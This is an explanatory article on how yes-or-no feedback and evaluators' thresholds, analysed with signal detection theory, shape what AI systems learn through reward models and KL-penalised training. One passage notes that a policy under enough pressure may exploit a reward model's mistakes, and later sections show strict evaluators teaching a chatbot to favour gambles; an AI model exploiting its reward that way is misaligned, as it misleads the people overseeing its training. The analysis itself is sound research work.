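# What approve-or-reject feedback loses, and how evaluators' thresholds shape what AI systems learn

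## How a yes-or-no verdict is made and becomes a reward

Many AI systems learn from feedback that has only two values. A person presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a chatbot's answer, a program checks whether code passes its tests, or a second AI model marks a solution right or wrong. Training then makes approved kinds of output more likely. These verdicts are easy to collect, but they leave out much of what the evaluator (the person, program or model that gives them) could have reported.

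In PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to language models, a user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. GPT-4 replied that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that officeholders change and that the user should check a current source. The user saw this reply beside one from another model, which said only "Jacob Zuma", and preferred GPT-4's. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses this exchange as a running example.

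Suppose instead that an evaluator sees only GPT-4's answer and presses thumbs-up, which adds a 1 to the training data. An excellent answer and a barely acceptable one would both have earned that 1. It also doesn't record whether the evaluator knew the answer or half remembered it, or whether they approved of the name, the caveat or the tone. A thumbs-down would have added the same 0 for a correct but long-winded reply as for one that named Zuma, who left office in 2018.

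Evaluators can supply these details if asked. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five language models checked restaurant recommendations. Along with its decision to accept or reject, each model gave a confidence from 0 to 100, a reason and the evidence it relied on, all of which a bare verdict leaves out.

### Quality, noise and a threshold

Signal detection theory is a mathematical model of decisions like this one. It grew out of radar work in the 1940s and 1950s, where operators had to decide whether a flicker on a screen was an aircraft or noise. David Green and John Swets set it out for psychologists in their 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*. They objected that researchers using older methods of measuring perception could not tell an observer with keen senses from one who simply says yes a lot.

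When the model is applied to feedback, each output has a true quality, which in the simplest version is either good or bad. The evaluator has only a noisy impression of this quality. The same answer may look a little better on one reading and a little worse on the next, because the evaluator is tired, skips a line, or happens to know the subject. The impression can be written as a number, x. Over many good outputs, x follows a bell curve, and over many bad outputs it follows a bell curve of the same width with a lower average. The two curves overlap, so a middling impression could have come from either kind of output. The evaluator approves the output if x is above a threshold and rejects it otherwise.

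Two numbers then describe the evaluator. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages divided by the noise (the standard deviation of either curve). An evaluator with a d′ of 0 cannot tell good from bad. With a d′ of 3 and a threshold halfway between the averages, about 93 percent of verdicts are right. The threshold, c, is measured on the same scale from the midpoint between the two averages. It is positive for a strict evaluator and negative for a lenient one.

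The threshold, c, and sensitivity are measured separately because they change for different reasons. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, note that observers largely control where they put their threshold and can move it to suit the task. Sensitivity depends on things like the difficulty of the material and the attention available. Telling an evaluator to be more careful may change c within a minute, but it will not teach them a subject they don't know, such as South African politics.

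From d′ and c follow the two rates that matter most for training. The correct approval rate, H, is the share of good outputs that the evaluator approves, and the false approval rate, F, is the share of bad outputs that the evaluator approves. If Φ(t) stands for the part of a standard bell curve that lies below t, then

H = Φ(d′/2 − c) and F = Φ(−d′/2 − c).

A stricter threshold lowers both H and F. Moving c alone therefore cannot reduce approvals of bad outputs without also increasing false rejections of good ones, whose rate is 1 − H. The difference H − F is called Youden's index, J. It is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality.

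### From a table of verdicts to d′ and c

In practice, one works backwards from counts to the two numbers. Suppose an evaluator has judged 300 chatbot answers, and someone with an answer key knows that 200 were good and 100 were bad.

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Bad answers | 30 | 70 | 100 |

So H = 180/200 = 0.90, F = 30/100 = 0.30 and J = 0.60. The next step needs the function z, which undoes Φ by turning a share of the bell curve back into a position: z(0.90) = 1.28 and z(0.30) = −0.52. Then

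d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 1.28 + 0.52 ≈ 1.81 (before rounding the z values)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)] = −½ (1.28 − 0.52) = −0.38.

The evaluator is fairly good at telling the answers apart and somewhat lenient. WISE's online tutorial *Signal Detection* has an exercise with the same two rates and d′. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) is the standard guide to these calculations.

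Accuracy alone can mislead because it depends on the mix of good and bad answers. In the table it is 250 out of 300, or 83 percent. If the same evaluator judged 100 good answers and 200 bad ones, the expected accuracy would drop to 77 percent, while J would stay at 0.60. With equal numbers of good and bad outputs, accuracy rises and falls with J. Teaching notes from the University of Birmingham give the share correct in that case as 0.5 + (H − F)/2, which is 80 percent here. More generally, accuracy mixes the ability to discriminate with the caution of the person deciding, according to the entry on the theory in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

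Small samples need a correction, because if an evaluator approves all of ten good answers, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026), a paper about testing how well people work with an AI assistant, recommends the usual one, which adds one half to the number of approvals and one to the total. The rate then becomes 10.5/11, or about 0.95.

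Collecting more verdicts at a single threshold cannot show whether the model of the evaluator is right. Because d′ and c are calculated from just two rates, some pair of values will fit any table, including one from an evaluator for whom the model is wrong. For instance, if impressions of bad answers vary more than impressions of good ones, a change in threshold alone can look like a change in d′. Checking for that requires verdicts at several thresholds or ratings on a scale.

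### Which response counts as positive

Below, approval is always the positive response, so H and F are both approval rates and a higher c means a stricter evaluator. Much of the literature on oversight instead treats rejection as the positive response, because the overseer's job is to catch errors. Chen and colleagues count a "hit" when the overseer rejects a flawed recommendation and a "false alarm" when the overseer rejects a correct one. Peh and colleagues likewise count a corrected error as a hit.

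To convert rates from the opposite convention, H is 1 minus the false-alarm rate and F is 1 minus the hit rate; d′ stays the same and c changes sign. Chen and colleagues, who use that convention, explain it with a hit rate of 99 percent and a false-alarm rate of 58 percent, which become F = 0.01 and H = 0.42. An evaluator with both rates would have a d′ of about 2.1 and a c of about +1.26, which is very strict; in the opposite convention, c would be about −1.26.

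### The best place for a threshold

Whether an evaluator is too strict depends on what the evaluator sees and on what mistakes cost. The theory has an exact answer for someone who knows both:

c = ln[(share bad ÷ share good) × (stakes on bad outputs ÷ stakes on good outputs)] ÷ d′

The shares are the base rates of bad and good outputs among those that reach the evaluator. Each stake is the payoff for the correct verdict minus the payoff for the wrong one, where the correct verdict is to reject a bad output or approve a good one. Unless both stakes are positive, there is no best threshold.

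For two bell curves of equal width, an impression x is e^(x·d′) times as likely to come from a good output as from a bad one. Multiplying this ratio by the odds of good to bad before looking gives the odds that this particular output is good. Approving is the better choice if those odds, weighted by the stakes, exceed 1. The threshold above is the value of x at which the weighted odds equal 1. Maniscalco and colleagues derive it in this form.

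For the evaluator in the table, good answers are twice as common as bad ones, so with equal stakes the best threshold is ln(0.5) ÷ 1.81 = −0.38, which is where the evaluator's threshold already was. This leniency is reasonable because most answers are good, so a doubtful one should be approved. If wrongly approving a bad answer does three times as much harm as wrongly rejecting a good one, as it might in medicine, the best threshold rises to ln(1.5) ÷ 1.81 = +0.22. At that threshold the evaluator approves about 75 percent of good answers and 13 percent of bad ones. Total mistakes rise from 50 to about 63, but if each wrongly approved bad answer counts as three mistakes, the total falls from 110 to about 89.

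Because the formula divides by d′, the best threshold moves further from the midpoint as the evaluator gets worse at the task. If there are still two good answers for each bad one and the stakes are equal, but d′ falls to 0.5, the most accurate threshold is −1.39. An evaluator using it approves 95 percent of good answers and 87 percent of bad ones. Accuracy is 67.5 percent, compared with 66.7 percent for approving everything unread. J is only 0.08, compared with 0.20 for a threshold at the midpoint.

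So a threshold can be best for accuracy but poor for telling good outputs from bad. Maniscalco and colleagues show that H − F is always greatest at c = 0, whatever the base rate, and stress that a threshold is optimal only for a stated goal. A moderator deciding which answers to publish has reason to follow the base rate, while a developer who wants training feedback to separate good outputs clearly from bad ones may prefer an evaluator who ignores it.

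Help from an automated classifier should also change an evaluator's threshold. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, studied people who had this kind of help. The best response to an alarm is to replace the overall base rate with the base rate among cases that set off the alarm. If a filter flags some of the 300 answers and half of the flagged answers are bad, the best threshold for those answers, at equal stakes, rises from −0.38 to 0.

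People do not follow the formula very closely. Koß, de la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues report in *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law* (2024) that people's thresholds often move less than they should in experiments, and that the shortfall is larger for unequal rewards than for unequal base rates. Animals sometimes move their thresholds too far.

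### People who check AI outputs

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue for applying signal detection theory to human oversight. Laws and ethical guidelines in many countries call for people to supervise AI in high-risk settings. Langer and colleagues argue that this reduces risk only if the supervisor reliably detects errors. They split reliable detection into how well people can detect errors and how readily they report one on given evidence. They count unfair outputs as errors, as well as inaccurate ones, but someone must first choose a standard of fairness.

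Chatbot feedback has the same difficulty, because H and F are defined only once somebody has sorted the outputs into good and bad. That is easy for answers about the South African presidency, but poems and marriage advice have no answer key, so for them d′ measures agreement with whatever standard the analyst picked.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone. Others had yes-or-no advice from GPT-4 that was set up to be right 70 percent of the time, and some of them also saw an explanation. Another group had tools for exploring the evidence but no advice. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups, but the threshold for answering yes did. Compared with working alone, it was 0.19 lower with a recommendation only, 0.34 lower with a recommendation and an explanation,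 and not significantly different with the tools.

An accuracy score would have missed all of this. Still, "bias" may be too strong a word, because the baseline threshold in their statistical model was +1.16, so people still lean towards no even after a fall of 0.34. Each person also gave only 20 judgments, and the task was a word puzzle with advice, which is fairly different from approving or rejecting what a model wrote. The forum post *Can we trust the judge* makes a related proposal for debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue and a human picks the winner. It suggests modelling the human judge with signal detection theory to allow for systematic errors, but this is a research plan and has no results yet.

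### From verdict to reward

For training purposes, a language model is a policy, which means it assigns a probability to every answer it might give to a prompt. Reinforcement learning has the model produce answers, gives each one a number called the reward, and shifts probability towards answers with higher rewards.

The simplest method uses the verdict itself as the reward, with 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. A good output then earns H on average and a bad one earns F. The difference, J, is the policy's only incentive to produce good outputs. If a share g of its outputs are good, its average reward is F + g × J. With the evaluator in the table, increasing the share of good outputs by ten percentage points raises the average reward by 0.06. If an evaluator approves everything, good and bad outputs all earn 1, so the policy has no incentive to improve.

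People cannot judge every answer that a model writes during training, so developers often use a reward model to score them. According to Liu and colleagues, this is usually a language model whose final layer is replaced by one that outputs a single number. It learns from stored human judgments and then scores new answers by itself. If those judgments are approvals and rejections, a natural choice is to have the number estimate the chance of approval. This recovers some of what single verdicts lose, because an average over many verdicts can take more than two values. But the number still measures approval rather than quality. Evaluators approve an answer whose quality is two noise units above the threshold 98 percent of the time and one four units above it practically always, so the two answers get nearly the same reward. The reward model also learns the evaluators' strictness along with their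 knowledge.

Yes-or-no is one format among several. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists binary responses, rankings or comparisons, and free text. A graded rating, such as one to five stars, fits the same model with more thresholds: five levels need four of them, and each can drift. In a comparison the evaluator says which of two answers is better. The usual statistical model, named after Bradley, Terry and Luce, makes the chance of preferring answer A depend only on the reward of A minus the reward of B. A general strictness towards both answers cancels out. So does any sign that both are terrible, since a comparison between two wrong presidents still has a winner. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) treats the format as one of several design decisions for which developers' technical reports often give partial reasons or none. (RLHF is short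 for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

Whichever format supplies the reward, training that simply maximises it can go wrong. A reward model is imperfect, and a policy under enough pressure may drift into answers that exploit its mistakes. Developers therefore commonly subtract a KL penalty, after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler, and have training maximise

average reward − τ × KL(policy ‖ starting policy).

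The KL term averages, over answers the new policy writes, the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability now and its probability at the start. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed and grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. The number τ sets how heavily this movement is penalized.

In the exact solution to this objective, which practical algorithms only approximate, each answer's new probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(reward/τ). With yes-or-no rewards, an answer's average reward is its chance of approval. If that chance is H for every good answer and F for every bad one, the odds of good to bad grow by a factor of e^(J/τ), where J is H − F. For example, if the policy starts with two good answers for each bad one and τ is 0.5, a J of 0.60 raises the odds to 6.6 to 1, or 87 percent good answers. If the evaluator's threshold shifts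 so that J is only 0.30, the policy reaches 78 percent.

Lowering the penalty τ raises the share of good answers if all bad answers are equally easy to recognize. At τ = 0.1, even the weaker evaluator would then yield about 40 good answers for each bad one. But when some bad answers look better than others, the same exponential multiplies the probability of the most convincing ones, and a lower τ makes that factor larger.

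## A calculated example: one evaluator, several thresholds

The calculations so far sorted outputs into good and bad. Real answers differ by degree, and the model can handle that with one change. Let q be an output's quality, which can now be any number. The evaluator's impression is q plus noise with standard deviation σ, and with a threshold of c the chance of approval is

P = Φ((q − c)/σ).

This reduces to the earlier formulas for H and F when σ = 1, good outputs have q = d′/2, and bad outputs have q = −d′/2.

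Suppose someone checks a chatbot's answers to questions about crashing software. If σ is 1, quality is measured in units of this person's noise. The person approves answers exactly at the threshold half the time, answers one unit better 84 percent of the time, and answers one unit worse 16 percent of the time.

The numbers below are based on three assumptions. The first is that the noise follows a bell curve. The second is that separate judgments have independent noise, which in practice requires several similar evaluators, since someone who reads the same answer twice will remember it. The third, and the shakiest, is that σ is the same whether the evaluator gives a verdict, a grade or a comparison.

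### How much of the impression a verdict keeps

Suppose the evaluator could report their impression directly, as an unrounded number. The average of n such reports has a standard error of σ/√n, so 100 reports estimate an answer's quality with a standard error of 0.1σ. We can measure how informative approve-or-reject verdicts are by counting how many are needed for the same precision.

The usual yardstick is Fisher information, which is 1 divided by the smallest variance that an unbiased estimate can have. An unrounded impression carries 1/σ². For a verdict, the information is the square of the slope of the approval curve (how fast P changes as quality changes) divided by the variance of a single verdict, P(1 − P). Writing u for (q − c)/σ and φ for the height of the standard bell curve, a verdict keeps this share of what the impression carried:

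φ(u)² ÷ [Φ(u) × (1 − Φ(u))].

*A Lower Bound for the Fisher Information Measure* (Stein, Mezghani and Nossek, 2013) derives an equivalent formula for a device that records only whether a noisy signal is above a set level. At the threshold, φ is 0.399 and P is one half, so the share is 0.159/0.25, or 2/π.

| Distance from threshold, in units of σ | Approval rate if above | Information kept | Verdicts for a standard error of 0.1σ |
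|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% | 157 |
| 1 | 84% | 44% | 228 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 13% | 763 |
| 3 | 99.87% | 1.5% | about 6,860 |

A one-bit verdict carries a surprising amount of information about a borderline answer, but very little about an answer far from the threshold, where nearly every verdict is the same. Of the 6,860 verdicts in the last row, only about nine would be rejections, and the whole estimate depends on those nine. The same holds below the threshold, with approvals and rejections swapped.

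One remedy is to have the evaluator use two thresholds. The evaluator could judge whether the answer is acceptable (c = 0) in half of the readings and whether it is excellent (c = 2) in the other half. For an answer of quality 2, the average information per verdict then rises from 13 to 38 percent. Without a record of which question each verdict answered, it is still about 27 percent.

### Scales with more levels

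A graded rating has several thresholds, so it can keep more of the impression. In *Optimal binning of continuous traits*, Wu, Rosa and colleagues (2026) calculate how much of the variance of a normally distributed quantity is kept when only its category is known. They study dairy cattle, whose build breeders commonly score from 1 to 9, but the mathematics is general. With normal noise and a scale centred on the output's true quality, the share of variance kept is also the share of Fisher information that a grade keeps. The idea is old. Hung and Kshirsagar (1984), in *A note on optimum grouping and the relative discriminating power*, credit a 1957 paper by Cox with working out how much information remains when a normal distribution is grouped into categories.

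Three levels, with cuts 0.61σ either side of the centre, keep 81 percent of the information. Four levels, with cuts at the centre and 0.98σ either side, keep 88 percent. Five levels, with cuts 0.41σ and 1.24σ either side, keep 92 percent. Adding more levels brings only small gains. *Optimal Scalar Quantization for Parameter Estimation* (2013) shows that the loss is approximately inversely proportional to the square of the number of levels. For bell-curve noise, this approximation holds from about 16 levels.

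The placement of the cuts matters more than the number of levels. If a three-level scale has its cuts at 3σ on either side, nearly every impression falls in the middle grade and the scale keeps only 2.9 percent of the information, far less than a single well-placed threshold keeps. *Optimal Scalar Quantization for Parameter Estimation* also shows that the best cut points depend on the quantity being estimated, so no fixed scale is best for every answer. However, a scale with several cuts loses less information when an answer is far from its centre. For an answer two noise units above the centre, the five-level scale above still keeps about 55 percent, against 13 percent for the approve-or-reject verdict.

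### One comparison against two verdicts

An evaluator comparing answers A and B makes two noisy measurements, one of each answer, as *A General Framework for Inferring Bayesian Ideal Observer Models from Psychophysical Data* describes. The noise in their difference has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, so A wins with probability Φ((q of A − q of B)/(√2 × σ)), which does not depend on the evaluator's threshold.

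A comparison takes two readings, so it should be judged against a pair of verdicts, one on each answer. If both answers are close to the threshold and to each other, each verdict measures quality with a variance of (π/2)σ², and the difference between two such measurements has a variance of πσ². A comparison starts with noise of variance 2σ² and keeps 2/π of the information, so its variance is also πσ². The two methods are therefore equally precise, and measuring the difference to within 0.1σ takes about 314 comparisons or 314 pairs of verdicts.

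If both answers are two units above the threshold, the number of comparisons needed stays at 314, but the number of verdict pairs needed rises to about 1,525, so a comparison is worth 4.9 times as much as a verdict pair. At three units, it is worth about 44 times as much. This is a strong argument for comparisons when a model already writes mostly acceptable answers and the developer wants to know which are better.

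Verdicts can also be more informative than comparisons. If A is two units above the threshold and B two units below, A wins 99.8 percent of comparisons, and a pair of verdicts gives 5.7 times as much information about the size of the difference as a comparison does. This hardly matters for ranking, since the order is already obvious. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) similarly explains that comparisons do poorly over a wide range of quality because very small or very large probabilities are hard to estimate. Comparisons also leave the general level of quality undetermined, so the paper has to set the average to zero by convention.

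In the model, numerical scores always beat comparisons, because the noise is the same in every format. Anyone with two scores can subtract them to get a comparison, and processing data cannot add information. But *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) found that people's noise differs between formats. When participants judged the areas of circles, 6 percent of their direct comparisons were wrong, against 17 percent of the comparisons reconstructed from separate estimates.

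A small reduction in noise is enough to change the ranking of the formats. For two answers of nearly equal quality, two unrounded scores measure the difference with a variance of 2σ². One comparison matches that once the noise in the difference falls by a fifth, from 1.41σ to 1.13σ. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* shows that the error shrinks at the same rate in both formats as judgments accumulate, so the choice depends on the noise per judgment and on how widely quality varies.

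Evaluators can also say how much better their preferred response is. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) note in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that the team behind the language model Llama 3 collected four strengths of preference, then merged the top two and discarded the rest. The paper proves that finer labels help a reward model learn, provided the labels are right on average. Suppose 80 percent of people would prefer response A to response B. A two-way label is then 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0, so its variance is 0.16. If evaluators may also answer 0.5 for a tie, they could answer 0.5 with probability 0.4 and 1 with probability 0.6. The average is still 0.8, but the variance is only 0.06.

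Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, get the opposite result from a different assumption. In their model, quality affects which answer wins, but once the winner is settled, the stated strength of the preference is unrelated to quality and only adds noise. Suppose answer A wins 60 percent of the time, and evaluators pick "better" (1 point) or "much better" (2 points) equally often whichever answer wins. To identify the better answer equally reliably, adding up the points takes about 12 percent more comparisons than counting wins.

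The disagreement is about whether large margins indicate large differences in quality. If the noise follows a bell curve, they do, and discarding the margins loses information, but they may not if some evaluators say "much better" about everything. Xu and colleagues show that large margins are rarer than small ones in basketball scores, film ratings and GPT-4's ratings of chatbot answers, but that pattern is consistent with both views.

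### What verdicts cannot reveal

All of these figures depend on knowing c and σ, and a developer who has only a log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down verdicts knows neither. The chance of approval depends only on (q − c)/σ, so it stays the same if quality and threshold rise by the same amount. Suppose approval climbs from 69 to 84 percent over a few months. Either the answers have improved by half a noise unit or the evaluators have become more lenient by the same amount, and collecting more verdicts of the same kind would not show which.

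Noise has the same problem. Let the threshold itself waver around c with standard deviation w. The chance of approval becomes

P = Φ((q − c)/√(σ² + w²)),

and the log reflects only the sum under the root. An expert with changeable standards and a steady but inattentive reader can leave identical records.

Perception researchers deal with the first problem by including trials whose content they know. They can then cancel the threshold by subtracting z scores, as in the formula for d′. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* explains that this assumes sensitivity stays constant while the threshold changes.

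A developer can do likewise by mixing in reference answers whose quality someone has established separately, say in points awarded by an expert panel. Two references are enough in principle. If their qualities are q₁ and q₂ and the z scores of their approval rates are z₁ and z₂, then the total noise s and the threshold are

s = (q₂ − q₁)/(z₂ − z₁) and c = q₁ − s × z₁.

Suppose that in January evaluators approve a 0-point reference 31 percent of the time and a 2-point reference 69 percent of the time. The z scores are −0.5 and +0.5, so the noise s is 2 points and the threshold c is 1 point. A new answer with 84 percent approval has a z score of 1 and is worth 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 points. By June the same references get 50 and 84 percent approval. The noise is still 2 points, but the threshold has dropped to 0, so a new answer with 84 percent approval is now worth only 2 points, a decline that a dashboard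 of approval rates would not show.

Which references to use depends on what the developer wants to know. References near the threshold give the most information about c but none about the noise, since an answer exactly at the threshold is approved half the time however noisy the evaluator is. *Scattering Measures and Information Geometry* (2026) gives the general result that a centred cut keeps 64 percent of the information about a bell curve's location and none about its width. The best references for estimating the noise lie about 1.6 noise units from the threshold, where evaluators approve 6 or 94 percent of the time. Engineers face a similar problem with receivers that turn a signal into single bits. According to *Performance Analysis for Pilot-based 1-bit Channel Estimation with Unknown Quantization Threshold* (2016), not knowing the threshold can greatly reduce precision even with known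 test signals, especially when the threshold is far from the centre.

Judging reference answers one at a time measures s, the total noise, but not how much of it comes from a wavering threshold. Measuring that share requires putting several references in the same session. If an evaluator is stricter on some days than on others, verdicts within a day will be correlated. If wavering accounts for a quarter of the noise variance and the threshold stays fixed within a session, two references at the average threshold get matching verdicts 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the threshold never moved. This test cannot detect wavering if the threshold changes independently with every answer. Comparisons between references could, because they don't involve a threshold, but only if σ is the same in both formats.

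All this holds only if evaluators treat the references like any other answer and someone can establish how good the references are.

### Strict evaluators reward gambles

A threshold also affects how much reward a chatbot gets for taking risks. Suppose a user's program keeps crashing and the cause is unclear. The chatbot can list the usual causes and how to check for them, which gives an answer of quality 1, or it can commit to a single diagnosis. Half the time the diagnosis is right and the answer has quality 3. The other half, the user wastes an afternoon on the wrong repair and the answer has quality −1. Both options have an average quality of 1, and the chatbot can't tell beforehand which diagnoses are right.

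With σ = 1 and a strict threshold of c = 2, the evaluator approves

- the cautious answer with probability Φ(−1) = 0.16
- the gamble with probability ½Φ(1) + ½Φ(−3) = 0.42.

With a lenient threshold of c = 0, the probabilities are

- Φ(1) = 0.84 for the cautious answer
- ½Φ(3) + ½Φ(−1) = 0.58 for the gamble.

At c = 1, both get 0.50. So if approval is the reward, the chatbot learns to gamble from the strict evaluator's verdicts and to be cautious from the lenient evaluator's, though neither evaluator has a preference about boldness.

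This happens because the approval curve is S-shaped. Below the threshold the curve bends upwards, so if an answer would probably be rejected anyway, making it worse lowers its chance of approval only a little, while making it better raises that chance a lot. Above the threshold the curve flattens, and the reverse is true. The gamble has the same chance of approval as a cautious answer of quality 1.80 under the strict evaluator and one of quality 0.20 under the lenient evaluator, a distortion of 0.80 in either direction.

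A developer can remove this effect by rewarding the z score of the approval probability rather than the probability itself. Since z(P) = (q − c)/σ, this reward is linear in quality. With c = 2, the cautious answer gets −1 and the gamble gets +1 or −3, which also averages −1. With c = 0, both average +1. The developer has to convert each output's probability before averaging, so each output needs its own approval estimate, either from repeated verdicts or from a reward model. If the developer averages first, the bold answers' overall approval rate of 0.42 at c = 2 converts to a z score of −0.20. That is higher than the cautious answer's −1, so the gamble is still favoured.

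Machine learning more often uses log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)). If the noise followed the logistic curve, which has slightly fatter tails than the bell curve, log-odds would remove the distortion exactly. With bell-curve noise, they overcorrect. At c = 2, the cautious answer scores −1.67 and the gamble −2.47, so the strict evaluator now discourages the gamble. At c = 0, the scores are +1.67 and +2.47, so the lenient evaluator now encourages it. In units of quality, the distortion shrinks from 0.80 to 0.42 and changes direction.

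Both conversions are least reliable at the extremes. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) analyses the problem for comparisons. It lets the reward be any increasing function of the probability that an answer wins. Choosing the log-odds gives the usual reward from the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. This reward has no upper limit, and an increase in the probability from 99 to 99.6 percent raises it about as much as an increase from 50 to 73 percent. If A beats B every time in the data, the optimal policy never produces B, however heavy the KL penalty. Such one-sided data can easily arise by chance. If A's true win rate is 80 percent, A wins all of three comparisons with probability 0.51.

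Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues therefore propose using the probability itself, which is bounded. They add that a separately trained reward model gives some protection, because in practice it doesn't learn the infinite rewards that would fit such data best.

The problem is just as bad with approvals. With 100 verdicts, the standard error of the z score is 0.13 for an answer at the threshold, 0.28 for one two units away and 0.83 for one three units away. At three units, there is also an 87 percent chance that all 100 verdicts agree, in which case the score is infinite. The usual correction for small samples makes the score finite, but if every verdict is an approval, it depends only on the number of verdicts: 1.69 for ten, 2.58 for a hundred and 3.29 for a thousand. Accidental presses also limit the score. If 2 percent of verdicts are random presses, half of them approvals, even a perfect answer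 gets only 99 percent approval and a z score of 2.33.

Developers could cap the z score at, say, −2 and +2, but this would bring back some of the distortion. Under the strict evaluator, the failed gamble would score −2 instead of −3, raising the gamble's average to −0.5, compared with −1 for the cautious answer. Any bounded reward must be nonlinear in quality somewhere, so it will favor or penalize some gambles relative to safe answers of the same average quality.

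### The threshold under a KL penalty

Training with a KL penalty of weight τ multiplies the odds of good to bad outputs by e^(J/τ), as given earlier, so the threshold affects the trained policy through its effect on J. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) analyses the case of a yes-or-no check that never errs, for which J is 1.

This example assumes an evaluator with a d′ of 1, a τ of 0.1, and a policy that initially produces equal numbers of good and bad outputs.

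| Threshold c | H | F | J | Odds multiplied by | Good outputs after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 99.4% | 93.3% | 0.061 | 1.8 | 65% |
| 0 | 69.1% | 30.9% | 0.383 | 46 | 98% |
| 1 | 30.9% | 6.7% | 0.242 | 11 | 92% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 0.6% | 0.061 | 1.8 | 65% |

The evaluator is equally able to tell good from bad in every row. Moving the threshold from 0 to 2 cuts the factor from 46 to 1.8, and a very lenient evaluator does just as badly as a very strict one. (Without a KL penalty a small J mainly makes learning slower, which matters for pass-or-fail checks that make mistakes.)

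Strictness hurts in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty because the result depends on the difference between H and F, and at c = 2 both are close to zero. An approval from a strict evaluator is still better evidence. Good outputs are 10.8 times as likely as bad ones to be approved at c = 2, compared with 2.2 times at c = 0. A developer who keeps the approved outputs and discards the rest should therefore prefer the strict evaluator, if they can generate about 27 outputs for each one kept instead of two.

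Lowering τ to about 0.016 would bring the factor at c = 2 back up to 46, but as usual it would also magnify other differences in approval. If evaluators approve neatly formatted answers one percentage point more often, a τ of 0.1 multiplies the odds of neat formatting by 1.1, and a τ of 0.016 multiplies them by 1.9.

The reward could also be the z score of the approval rate. The gap between good and bad outputs is then d′ at any threshold, and a τ of 0.261 gives a factor of 46 in every row. But z scores are also hard to estimate at extreme thresholds. At c = 2, a bad output's approval rate is 0.6 percent, so there is a 54 percent chance that 100 verdicts on it include no approvals.

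Dymetman recommends choosing the desired share of valid outputs and calculating the penalty from it, because the same τ has very different effects on different starting models. The evaluator's threshold is another reason to do this. Going from 50 to 90 percent good outputs requires a τ of 0.45 with an error-free check, 0.17 with the evaluator above at c = 0, and 0.028 at c = 2. A team that reuses the τ from an earlier project with more lenient evaluators may get much less improvement, or much more, than it planned.

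The exponential formula describes the ideal policy, which a real model may be unable to represent. Dymetman illustrates this with a tiny model that writes three-symbol sequences, where nine of the 27 possible sequences are valid. Because the model can look back only one symbol, it cannot reproduce the ideal mix of valid sequences. With an exponent of 5, it put 97 percent of its probability on three valid sequences, and with an exponent of 10, it put 97 percent on just one. The exponent in the table above is 3.8 at c = 0. Raising it to make up for a noisy evaluator could therefore reduce variety, even if the evaluator is equally likely to approve every valid output.

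The penalty magnifies the evaluator's effect on risk in the same way. Suppose the chatbot that diagnoses crashes chooses between a cautious answer and a gamble, with approval as the reward and τ = 0.1. Training with the strict evaluator multiplies the odds of gambling by about 14, and training with the lenient one divides them by about 14. The two chatbots' odds of gambling would then differ by a factor of about 190, although their evaluators perceive quality equally well and the two kinds of answer are equally good on average.

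## How evaluators' standards move when good behaviour becomes common

If training works, bad outputs become rare. Evaluators who once rejected half the answers may read dozens without finding one to reject. The calculations so far held the threshold fixed while the policy improved, but people's thresholds depend on the mix of outputs they see. Experiments have given conflicting results about which way thresholds move.

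### The best threshold for a changing mix

Suppose an evaluator with a d′ of 2 wants as many right verdicts as possible. The formula for the best threshold then makes c depend only on how common bad outputs are.

| Bad outputs in the mix | Best threshold c | Bad outputs caught | Good outputs rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84% | 16% | 0.68 |
| 10% | −1.10 | 46% | 1.8% | 0.44 |
| 1% | −2.30 | 10% | 0.05% | 0.10 |

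In the last row, the evaluator rejects about 15 of 10,000 outputs, 10 of them correctly, and approves 90 bad ones. The evaluator can still tell good outputs from bad as well as before, but approving is now the better choice for all but the worst-looking outputs.

Payoffs can cancel this effect. If 10 percent of outputs are bad, there are nine good ones for each bad one, so weighting a false approval nine times as heavily as a false rejection moves the best threshold back to the neutral value of 0. In 1,000 outputs, the neutral threshold produces about 159 mistakes and the accuracy-maximising threshold about 70. If each false approval counts nine times, the totals become 286 and 501. If only 1 percent of outputs were bad, a false approval would have to count 99 times as much as a false rejection to have the same effect.

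The learning signal weakens as good outputs become common. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, which adjusts the policy slightly after each verdict, the average push towards good outputs is proportional to g(1 − g) × J, where g is the share of good outputs. When bad outputs fall from 50 to 1 percent, g(1 − g) shrinks by a factor of 25 with any evaluator, because the policy produces so few bad outputs to learn from. The shift in the evaluator's threshold weakens the push by a further factor of 7.

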